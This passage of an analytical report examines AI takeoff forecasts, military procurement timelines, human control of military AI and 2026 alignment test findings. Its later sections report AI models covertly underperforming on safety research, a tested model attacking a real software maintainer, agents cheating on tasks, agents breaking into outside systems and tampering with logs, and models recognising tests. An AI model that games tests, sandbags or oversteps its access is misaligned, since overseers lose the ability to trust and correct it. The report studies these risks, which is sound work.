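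The overlap with alignment research is also weaker evidence about military thinking than it seems. Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both major funders of AI safety research, are among the donors who help pay for RAND's Geopolitics of AGI Initiative. RAND says donors have no influence over its findings, but they may well have influenced which questions its researchers had the money to study.

### A country that can't win the race

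Most American allies can neither win a race to AGI nor credibly threaten sabotage, so their main option is to prepare. On March 26, 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a workshop in Ottawa with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in 2026 as *AI National Security Scenarios*.

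The organizers considered five paths for AI up to 2030, from a stall to exponential growth. On the second-fastest path, progress accelerates, possibly because AI automates its own research, and reaches AGI by 2030. On the fastest, many AGI systems working in parallel produce superintelligence. The organizers then combined the speed of progress with two other variables, how controllable AI is and how many developers are near the front, to make five scenarios:

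- AI stalls near its present level but becomes more controllable;
- advanced AI short of AGI makes society fragile, though users can mostly control it;
- two or more controllable superintelligences compete;
- one actor controls the only superintelligence;
- at least one superintelligence escapes control.

Resilience is most useful in the first two, and Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend stronger cyber defenses and better detection of new pathogens. For the last one, which they don't suggest anyone could ride out, they want governments to prevent any actor from building AGI or superintelligence until a legitimate process finds the global risk tolerable. They also suggest considering rules that would make sabotage and retaliation predictable, to reduce the risk of sudden escalation. This makes the workshop's approach broader than Rideout. Its published conclusions don't commit the Canadian government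 to anything.

### Years of preparation, months of change

Resilience takes time to build, and RAND's writers have mostly expected states to have that time. In 2025, Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s and thought armies and economies would need more than a few years after that to absorb it. Mazarr also forecasts gradual change. These expectations have looked less reliable since November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up sharply.

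Mueller replies that what leaders believe about AGI affects stability more than how fast it arrives, and that a state could start changing those beliefs immediately. Mazarr says his strategy has "shock absorbers" for moments that turn out to be sudden. Freedom of Action treats a near danger as a reason to spend more on defenses. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think AGI could be as little as one or two years away, so they conclude that governments should raise awareness, study the risks and develop policy at the same time.

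Preparing is sensible but has limits. A government can write emergency plans and test its backups within months, but it can't move large data centers or rebuild a power grid that quickly. It may also be falling behind. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) find in *Load-Bearing* that AI is being built into the core functions of US critical infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard against the risks.

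A rapid takeoff raises a more serious problem because AI, unlike nuclear missiles, might redesign itself while the other side waits. *Analytical Evaluation Report* warns that riding out the transition could then "merely postpone strategic irrelevance". Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, offers the best reason to think otherwise. He expects AI accidents to become normal, as the sociologist Charles Perrow argued accidents are in complex, tightly connected systems. The winner would then be the country that gains most from AI after subtracting the damage, which might not be the country that reached advanced AI first.

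Resilience can make up for a late start if the benefits of AI grow slowly enough. Suppose AI is worth 100 a year to each country. The leader loses 60 of that to accidents, while a more careful follower starts two years later and loses 30. The leader gains 40 a year and the follower 70, so the follower's total overtakes the leader's about four years and eight months after the leader starts. Now suppose the benefits grow every year, the follower stays two years behind, and the leader still loses 60% of its benefits to accidents and the follower 30%. If growth is faster than about 32% a year, the follower never catches up unless accidents become bad enough to stop the leader.

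### What it costs to wait

Clark, whose company, Anthropic, develops AI, concludes from RAND's paper that keeping every option open requires spending a lot of money now. He thinks current US policy mostly resembles Acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on seatbelts, headlights or brakes.

The value of waiting depends on how soon a government can learn whether people can coexist with superintelligence. Suppose the odds are even, and developing it is worth 100 if they can and 0 if they can't, while a halt is worth 40 either way. Committing to development now is worth 50 on average. A government that learned the answer before choosing would get either 100 or 40, for an average of 70, so waiting would add 20. But companies keep working while the government waits. If there is a 75% chance that the answer comes too late for a halt, waiting adds only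 5, minus the cost of the preparations.

RAND's spending plan could improve those odds. A moratorium is possible only if states can verify it, and they have to develop the methods before they need them. A government committed to Acceleration might not pay for that work or for better information about AI programs. But the strategies also interfere with each other. A country that keeps developing AI to preserve the option of Dominance may convince its rivals that a moratorium is a trick, and each advance it makes brings forward the date by which it would have to stop.

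## How fast would it be, and could armed forces keep up?

People arguing about how quickly AI will transform war often conflate three durations. Capability time is how long AI takes to gain an ability, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software. Development time is how long engineers then need to turn that ability into a working weapon or tool. Fielding time is how long an armed force takes to buy it, train people on it and get it to units. Takeoff models estimate capability time, while defense planners know most about fielding time.

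Automated AI research would shorten the wait for a new weapon proportionally more if the weapon is quick to develop and field. Suppose it cuts the time AI takes to gain some capability from two years to two months. If the capability leads to a hacking tool that takes another three months to develop and field, the total falls from 27 months to 5. If it leads to a submarine that takes another twelve years, the total falls from 14 years to 12 years and 2 months.

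### What METR measured at Anthropic

Outsiders now have a measurement related to capability time for one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

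The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic therefore made roughly as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation for the difference is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case some of the acceleration would not be real. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

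METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, which would mean that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues use that figure in their forecasts. In their own model, the probability of a speed-up that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%, even with the most aggressive settings.

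Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, because it could help other developers move faster. Takeoff modelers would want both to estimate r, and a foreign intelligence service would also want them. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one of METR's central conclusions is that it saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but the public has the least evidence for that conclusion.

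A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in research labor, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

1. A model's capability depends on better software and on more computing power for training. If software alone accounts for the doubling, software has to improve about two to three times as fast as before.
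2. Better software depends on researchers' labor and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster, labor has to rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the necessary gain is larger still, perhaps tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, close to Cotra's estimate. If both are right, the frictions in takeoff models are strong but haven't stopped the acceleration, because the company is getting only twice the progress from the equivalent of ten times the labor.

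### A threshold and a six-week delay

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". A company meets it when its overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's findings showed that Anthropic had already met it. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's estimate describes the past year, so it and Anthropic's filing support each other less than they seem to.

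In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August report that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his argument that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei also said that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months.

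The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low, but the reasoning is sound. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its researchers can spend the six weeks finding better methods and then use them in the delayed model.

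Amodei also proposed that companies wait before using each new frontier model for research. This would cause a longer delay because it slows the feedback loop itself. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. If it kept this up throughout a takeoff, Lifland expects that full automation of AI research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same project's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait would be shorter than the Pentagon's annual budget cycle.

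### Two clocks

*Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, argues that defense planners can no longer reliably predict what science will look like when their weapons are in service. It describes defense planning as relying on two synchronized clocks, one for the pace of a country's weapons programs and one for the pace of the science available to its enemies, and says that AI speeds up only the second.

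Generous and colleagues support this by asking what an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have predicted from the trends of the time.

- **Protein structure:** Accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, biologists would have waited until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold has already achieved.
- **Weather simulation:** An AI model called FourCastNet ran 45,000 times as fast as traditional methods. With computers doubling in speed every 18 months, hardware alone would have taken until 2045 to produce that gain.
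- **Materials:** An AI project identified nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, while researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year. At the old rate, this would have taken 160 years.

These errors are very large, but Generous and colleagues chose the cases after the successes had happened. The cases show that a forecast can be wrong by decades, but they are much weaker evidence of how often that happens across all the fields a weapon depends on. They also measure only capability time. A list of compounds that a model predicts to be stable is useful, but someone still has to make the material, shape it into armor and test it by shooting at it.

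Generous and colleagues make a more original argument about development time. A hard codebreaking problem might need six mathematicians from different fields, each paid $20,000 a month. In a year, the team might produce one promising idea, at a cost of about $1.4 million. Generous and colleagues estimate that AI agents can generate and test a thousand new algorithms in minutes for a few hundred dollars, an approach they call "scientific strip-mining". If a thousand attempts cost $300, each costs 30 cents, and the agents are worth using even if a single attempt is over four million times less likely to succeed than the team's idea.

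This approach works only if someone can check each answer easily. Codebreaking is an ideal case, since a program can confirm that it has factored a number. Generous and colleagues also mention shaped charges, which focus an explosion to pierce armor, and new ways of finding submarines. A simulation can eliminate most bad designs for either, but engineers eventually have to test the charge with real explosives or the sensor at sea.

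Defenders adapt very slowly. The United States began building the first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031, and the class should serve until late in the century. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes about a decade. Generous and colleagues conclude that the country may be unable to modify its current deterrent fast enough, or may find no modification that works. They would prefer that it prepare many different ways of retaliating, including some it developed but never deployed, but they admit that this could start an arms race.

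The weak point of these analyses is that they mostly compare how fast an attacker can make discoveries with how fast a defender can field new technology. A Chinese laboratory that found a new way to detect submarines in 2028 would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean, which would give the US Navy some time to respond. The comparison is fair for a cyberattack on a command network, because the attacker has almost nothing to build.

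### How long fielding takes

The American defense budget alone takes nearly two years from first drafts to available money. The armed services draft their spending plans in the first half of a calendar year, the Pentagon reviews them in the fall, and the president normally sends the request to Congress the following February. The money becomes available that October if Congress passes the budget on time, which it rarely does. Until the budget passes, temporary funding laws generally prevent the Pentagon from starting new programs. The Pentagon can move money between existing programs or ask for emergency funds, but these are exceptions.

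Even after armed forces secure funding, they need time to develop weapons. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2025 that major weapons programs were expected to take almost 12 years on average from their formal start to a first usable capability.

China plans over similar periods. The PLA has goals for 2027, its centenary; for 2035, when it is supposed to have basically completed its modernization; and for mid-century, when it is supposed to be "world-class". These are political milestones more than delivery dates, and outsiders can't easily tell how quickly the PLA moves from a decision to a weapon. It doesn't have to wait for a legislature to argue over the budget, but a general who has promised Xi a result by 2027 has a reason to keep buying what he ordered years earlier.

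War can make fielding much faster. Ukraine's small attack drones, which a pilot steers through a video feed, came largely from hobby racing and used commercial parts, so capability time was close to zero. In December 2023, almost two years into the full-scale war, President Zelensky promised a million drones for the next year, and Ukrainian manufacturers exceeded that. In February 2024 he ordered a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems. Designs changed much faster than the organization did. As jamming improved, both sides began flying drones on fiber-optic cables, which can't be jammed. About two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for fielding cheap hardware in bulk when a country is fighting for survival and the technology already works.

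Armed forces can adopt software even faster. Anthropic and Palantir announced in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to American defense and intelligence agencies, and less than two years later Central Command was using it in the campaign against Iran. It helped that Claude could be added to Palantir's Maven system, which was already in place because the Pentagon had started the underlying project in 2017. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy sets a goal of deploying the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

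That would be a remarkable change from November 2025, when Generous and colleagues complained that a shortage of suitable computers and slow procurement kept the best models out of much of the most important defense work. The 30 days also start only when a company releases a model to the public, so an army that met Hegseth's target every time could still be several months behind the company that supplied it. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress hadn't accelerated, apart from one jump. The acceleration is clear once Anthropic's unreleased internal models are included.

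### A takeoff and a budget on one calendar

The table compares the November forecasts by Lifland and colleagues with the plans of the American and Chinese armed forces. The forecasters assume that nobody deliberately slows down, and the Pentagon dates are for a weapons program that an official proposes in early 2027.

| Date | Takeoff forecast | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| February 2027 | Earliest median estimate for a superhuman AI researcher | The president's budget request for 2028 is due, too early to include the new program |
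| July–September 2027 | A simple extrapolation of AI's research judgment reaches the same milestone | The services finish their plans for 2029, with the new program in them; the PLA's 2027 goal falls due |
| End of 2027 | 35–65% chance that AI can automate all white-collar work | Pentagon reviews the 2029 plans |
| Mid-2028 | Latest of the simple extrapolations for a superhuman AI researcher | Congress debates the 2029 budget |
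| October 2028 | | First money for the new program, if Congress is on time |
| 2031 | | First Columbia-class submarine finished |
| 2035 | | PLA's modernization goal falls due |
| Late 2040 | | New program delivers its first usable weapons, if it takes 12 years |

If the forecast is right, AI research will be fully automated before the Pentagon can spend any money on the new program. Anthropic's six-week delay is too short to change any row of the table.

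The forecast could easily be wrong. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz 2026) collects reactions to METR's estimate that range from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI systems might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months, to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030. There are also many skeptics. But Christiano and Patel differ by only a few years, which is much less time than one weapons program takes.

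The planner has a problem even if there is no intelligence explosion. If AI progress stays at twice the old pace, AI will advance as much as it would have in about 27 years at the old pace by the time the new program delivers in late 2040, almost 14 years after the official proposed it. Anyone who designed the weapon around the old trend will have misjudged the technology by more than a decade.

The time it takes to build military hardware is just as much a problem for people who expect superintelligence to decide wars quickly. In a 2028 war, both sides would fight with roughly the ships, aircraft and missiles they had in 2027. They could have far better software and might have a great many new drones, but they would have no new submarines.

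### Where each duration misleads

Takeoff writers go wrong when they treat a capability as a fielded weapon. Aschenbrenner's claim of a century of military progress in less than a decade covers all three durations, but the evidence for it mainly concerns the first. The doubling METR found doesn't support the claim either, because METR measured it on well-specified tasks and considers the link to broader abilities uncertain.

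Defense planners make a different mistake when they treat 12 years as fixed. Much of that time goes to white-collar work such as design, contracts, reviews and paperwork. If this work takes up half of a 12-year program and AI makes it ten times faster, the program takes 6.6 years. Even if AI did this work instantly, the other half would still take six years, so anyone who argues for much faster fielding has to explain how manufacturing and testing would speed up too.

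Planners also tend to compare new technology with their own schedule, when the rival's schedule matters more. Suppose both sides can get equally good models, but one army takes 6 months to field them and the other takes 18. The slower army is always a year behind. If AI progress doubles in speed, that one-year gap equals two years of progress at the old pace, even though neither army has slowed down. A moderate acceleration therefore strengthens the argument that adoption decides military advantage, but a large one could undermine it. The side with the better research program might then have models the other side can't get at all.

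For now, capability time probably matters most in cyber operations and codebreaking, where there is little to build, and fielding time matters most for submarines and nuclear warheads. Drones are in between, though they are much closer to cyber operations and codebreaking for a country that already has the factories and trained operators than for one that doesn't.

A government could get better evidence by recording when each new capability first appeared inside an AI company, when engineers had a working military version, and when ordinary units were using it. The takeoff modelers' timelines matter more if the total time keeps shrinking as models improve, while the defense planners' matter more if units still take 18 months to receive models even when the models improve twice as fast. The records should separate software from hardware, because a combined average would misrepresent both.

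Development time needs its own test because it is the least measured of the three. Generous and colleagues want a large computing center where AI agents would work on defense problems. They guess that adversaries are, or soon will be, using such systems to generate and evaluate tens of thousands of breakthroughs a week, but they offer no evidence for that number. An American center could provide some evidence by counting how many of its own ideas survived physical testing and how long the testing took. If it had a thousand promising designs but only two working prototypes after a year, that would suggest that testing had replaced research as the main limit on development speed.

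## Could the process be controlled?

Officers and alignment researchers both want people to keep control of AI, but they mean different things by "control". To an officer, control mostly means that orders come from someone entitled to give them, a person takes part in any decision to use force, and equipment performs in the field as it did in testing. An alignment researcher asks whether the system has the aims its developers intended, and whether people could still correct it or shut it down if it didn't. Automated AI research adds the risk that a system will pass on its flaws to the successor it helps build.

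Control can mean that a person approves each action or that the system does what its designers intended, and an AI system can meet one definition without the other. An air defense battery that fires on incoming missiles without human approval may be doing exactly what its designers wanted. Conversely, an officer could personally approve every strike on a list from an AI system that had learned to make its recommendations look sound, whether or not they were.

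### A person in the firing decision

The United States and China discussed human control of AI several times in 2026, but put little in writing. After a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included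 that agreement.

"Involved" is also a vague word. It could mean that an officer approves every shot, or that last month he wrote the rules a machine now follows. Neither government could easily tell from outside which the other was doing.

Even the strictest rule requiring a person to decide on each strike would do nothing about a system's aims. Suppose an American company uses its current model to write training examples for the next one, and the current model sometimes reports a task as finished when it isn't. The next model learns to do the same. The company sells it to the Pentagon, where it reports to a targeting officer that it has checked for civilians near a building, though it hasn't. The officer considers the report and approves the strike. A person made the decision, as the rule requires, but the flaw was introduced a year earlier in training, which the rule doesn't cover.

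A firing rule is still worth having because it gives someone a chance to notice a bad recommendation, but it covers only the last step. The New Republic made a similar complaint about nuclear weapons in June 2026, arguing that assurances about a "human in the loop" had drawn attention away from AI in "left of launch" operations, which take place before any missile is launched. Even the last step may lack a firm rule. *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* (Hirsh, 2025) quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who as of September 2025 knew of no standing Pentagon guidance on whether AI belongs in nuclear command and control.

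### The case for giving AI real authority

Some military writers doubt that a firing rule could survive a serious war. Hill and Gerras (2024), two professors at the US Army War College, argue in *Beyond Belief* that the United States should lead in developing "empowered military AI", which makes lethal decisions independently. Like the PLA thinkers who foresaw a battlefield singularity, they expect combat to become too fast for anyone to approve each action. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose."

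If 60 drones arrive within two minutes and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, he can approve only 12 shots in that time. He will soon start approving shots in batches or with barely a look. Hill and Gerras warn that such shortcuts would undermine the AI system as well.

Hill and Gerras also think rivals will build these systems whatever the United States does. Russia and China have shrinking working-age populations, and their leaders have reason to fear that their own soldiers might one day turn against them. Both would also fear that the United States might build such systems first. Hill and Gerras therefore expect that arms control won't stop empowered AI, though it might still prevent a ruinous arms race and keep systems with no safety controls from spreading. They think the United States would need empowered AI weapons of its own to have any influence over the rules.

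Hill and Gerras want AI to be given authority only after it beats the best human experts in simulated battles full of uncertainty. They would need to see a serious effort fail repeatedly before accepting that AI can't do this, and they think that effort would probably take decades and at least hundreds of billions of dollars. Some early results from their own college are discouraging. In experiments there with Army staff officers, described in Military Strategy Magazine, language models lacked reliable computation, real geospatial reasoning and dependable long-term memory. Findings like these go out of date quickly, which is a reason to keep testing.

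The bigger difficulty is that an AI model, unlike a tank, can sometimes tell when it is being tested, and a test of skill reveals a system's aims only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. Armed forces may also be losing patience with testing. INSS's *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power*, from the US National Defense University, warns that competition to adopt AI can make institutions less tolerant of deep evaluation. Hegseth has already created a board to waive requirements that slow AI delivery.

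Their point about authoritarian regimes has a similar gap, because a ruler who replaces unreliable soldiers with AI gets a more obedient army only if the AI has the aims he thinks it has.

Hill later considered plans that people can't evaluate. In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) ask whether a commander would stake thousands of lives on a strategy when all his training suggests it will fail. If AI becomes better than the best officers, some of its best plans will look wrong to them, as will its worst, and a human in the loop may be unable to tell them apart.

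### A weapon that could change its purpose

Hill and Gerras would adapt existing military practice to AI. In his article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026), Zweibelson argues that AGI would break the frameworks behind that practice. He mainly compares AGI with nuclear weapons, which do only what people built them to do. AGI, in his view, would be the first superweapon able to change its own purpose, and it could turn against its operators in ways they might not detect.

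Zweibelson uses a car to explain why AI failures are harder to trace than mechanical ones. If a Tesla crashes because its brakes failed, engineers can find the broken part. If it crashes because of a decision by its onboard AI, they can't point to the code responsible, because developers train AI models instead of assembling them from parts they understand. He expects the problem to get worse once AI improves itself, until engineers can only guess what a system is doing and their current alignment techniques no longer work.

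Zweibelson also thinks military theory will stop applying. Western doctrine mostly follows the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz in treating war as a contest between states that use armies to break each other's will. Zweibelson imagines a "phantasmal war", in which AGI attacks a society's shared sense of what is real, so that soldiers never leave their barracks. The game theorist Anatol Rapoport used "eschatological" for the belief that history is heading toward one final battle. Zweibelson borrows the term for his "techno-eschatology", in which AGI could bring about that battle.

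Much of this is assertion. Zweibelson uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, so he says little about systems that are only as capable as a competent staff officer. Many alignment researchers worry that their techniques will fail on much smarter systems, but nobody has shown that the techniques must fail. He also wants the "Free World" to win the race to superintelligence, even though it might destroy the winner. RAND's model of the race has a milder version of this problem, because it counts uncontrolled AGI only as part of the cost *c*.

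Still, Zweibelson is unusual in writing for a military audience about control in the sense alignment researchers use. Rong and Hu did so more briefly in PLA Daily when they asked whether people could control a powerful AGI at all.

### What testers found in 2026

By late 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about how well developers control their systems in this sense. Anthropic had said that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR tentatively agreed in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and it gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public,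 METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

If an AI system is safe mainly because it is weak, it becomes less safe as it improves. This is a problem for anyone planning to automate AI research, because the purpose of that research is to improve the system.

A staff officer who dislikes an order can carry it out badly without refusing it. OpenAI found something similar in its GPT-6 Astra model and described it in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Employees had seen the model abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as capabilities research and about 10% when it framed the work as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

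The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI says it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. But the model didn't tell anyone it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A company that relied on such a model for both kinds of work could get about three-eighths less done on safety, and its managers might think this was because safety research is hard.

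In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without cyber safeguards. During the test, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. Its researchers later replayed the scenario and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

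Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test. An army that granted authority to AI based on test results, as Hill and Gerras propose, would need to know whether the models had become better behaved or better at recognizing tests.

*Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), from the security startup Gray Swan, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the other end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Because cheating rates differ so much between Google's own models, a ministry can't just choose a careful company and stop checking.

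Even the lowest rate would produce many cases of cheating when AI does most of the work. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's chips could supply 20 million researcher-days every day. If each researcher-day were a single task and 0.8% of tasks involved cheating, there would be 160,000 cases a day. Ordinary research may prompt less cheating than Gray Swan's scenarios, and most of the cases might be trivial, but no human staff could read them all to check.

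### How a flaw could outlast the system that had it

Chan and colleagues describe how automation could weaken oversight just as oversight becomes more necessary. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and gradually lose the expertise to fix them. AI could check AI instead, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably, and recent systems have become harder to oversee. A misaligned system could then "poison" a successor it helped build, so that retiring the first system would not remove the flaw.

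Checking works best when the checkers make different mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss one flaw in ten, all three will miss only one flaw in a thousand. If the reviewers are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss the same one flaw in ten.

AI systems might also cooperate when their developers expect them to work separately. Chan and colleagues recount a case in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal agents separate cybersecurity tests. The agents coordinated, went beyond their assigned task, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions.

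The risk also grows with the number of generations. Suppose each new system has a 5% chance of acquiring a serious flaw that every check misses. The chance that at least one system has acquired such a flaw is about 19% after four generations and about 40% after ten. Human researchers who need ten years to produce ten generations have years to find the flaw by using the earlier systems. If automated researchers produce ten generations in one year, people have much less time to look, even though the risk per generation is the same.

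None of the 2026 findings shows a model deliberately passing its aims to a successor. AI could also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues point out, and so lower the 5%. OpenAI's results are a reason not to assume this will happen, at least while a model can quietly do worse on safety research than on other work.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

Alignment researchers pay much less attention to accidents with ordinary military AI. Chan and colleagues, for example, sort the dangers of an intelligence explosion into three kinds: change that outpaces society, loss of control, and the erosion of checks on power. An accident in which an analyst believes a chatbot's mistake doesn't fit well into any of them. Biddle argues in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (2026) that fear of rogue AI has crowded out concern about this kind of danger.

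His example comes from the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. An intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, based on CNN's reporting, describes how an analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying nuclear components. The analyst didn't notice the error and used AI again to format the report, which then looked like any other. Commanders took it as accurate. Military aircraft were already in the air and boarding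 teams were getting ready when officials examined the report more closely, found the mistake and halted the operation.

Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, adds that the analyst worked for US Special Operations Command and that CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reports that CNN also did not specify what the ship was really carrying or where it was going. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

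These accounts and a shorter one, Ruberry's *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* (2026), all rely on CNN's reporting from four unnamed sources, so they don't confirm one another. The sources' description of the error is specific and plausible, but how close it came to causing a war is much less certain. One source said the report "almost started a war", and Biddle writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. The Maritime Executive is more cautious, judging that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident, which could have grown into a wider conflict in the wrong circumstances.

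Nothing in the reporting suggests that the chatbot had aims of its own, and people were involved at every stage, as Bessent's principle would require. The analyst and the commanders missed the mistake, and other officials later caught it because they had time to look again. The case supports keeping people in the decision, but only if they have enough time and a reason to doubt what they read.

The best-known precedent is the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov's decision to report a satellite warning of a missile attack as a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the warning. The Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* retells the story and argues that military AI is reducing the time available for such judgments, because the systems now entering service in all nine nuclear-armed states are faster than Petrov's console. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need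 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, add that current AI can amplify leaders' mental blind spots and overwhelm them with information in a crisis.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* takes the opposite view of AI's role. The disagreement is partly about whom to blame. If a boarding had led to war in the spring, people would have started the war because they believed a machine's output.

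Better models won't necessarily solve the problem of overreliance on AI. An analyst who sees a chatbot make a mistake every day will check its work, but one who sees a mistake every two years probably won't. Automated AI research could produce more accurate systems that people question less and use for far more reports.

### What armed forces already know how to manage

Defense writers can reply that armed forces have always used dangerous and imperfect systems. They guard nuclear warheads, store unstable explosives and fly aircraft that sometimes crash, and they manage the danger with inspections, drills and backup systems. Hill and Gerras add that governments have been better at regulating how armed forces use a technology after it spreads than at preventing its development.

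CNN's sources described comparable errors before the ship incident and said that the military had no standard joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when it identifies and selects targets. Commanders could reduce such errors by requiring analysts to label AI-generated conclusions and confirm them with a second source. In Feng's article, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommends the same traditional cross-checking. Shen Yi of Fudan University, also quoted in the article, wants the two countries to set up mechanisms to keep technical failures from turning into crises, which they could do without sharing algorithms or military models. The incident channel that Washington announced in September could serve this purpose if both sides use it.

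The reply is weaker for automated AI research. Unlike a torpedo, an AI system can develop different faults over time, behave better when it is being inspected, and help design its successor.

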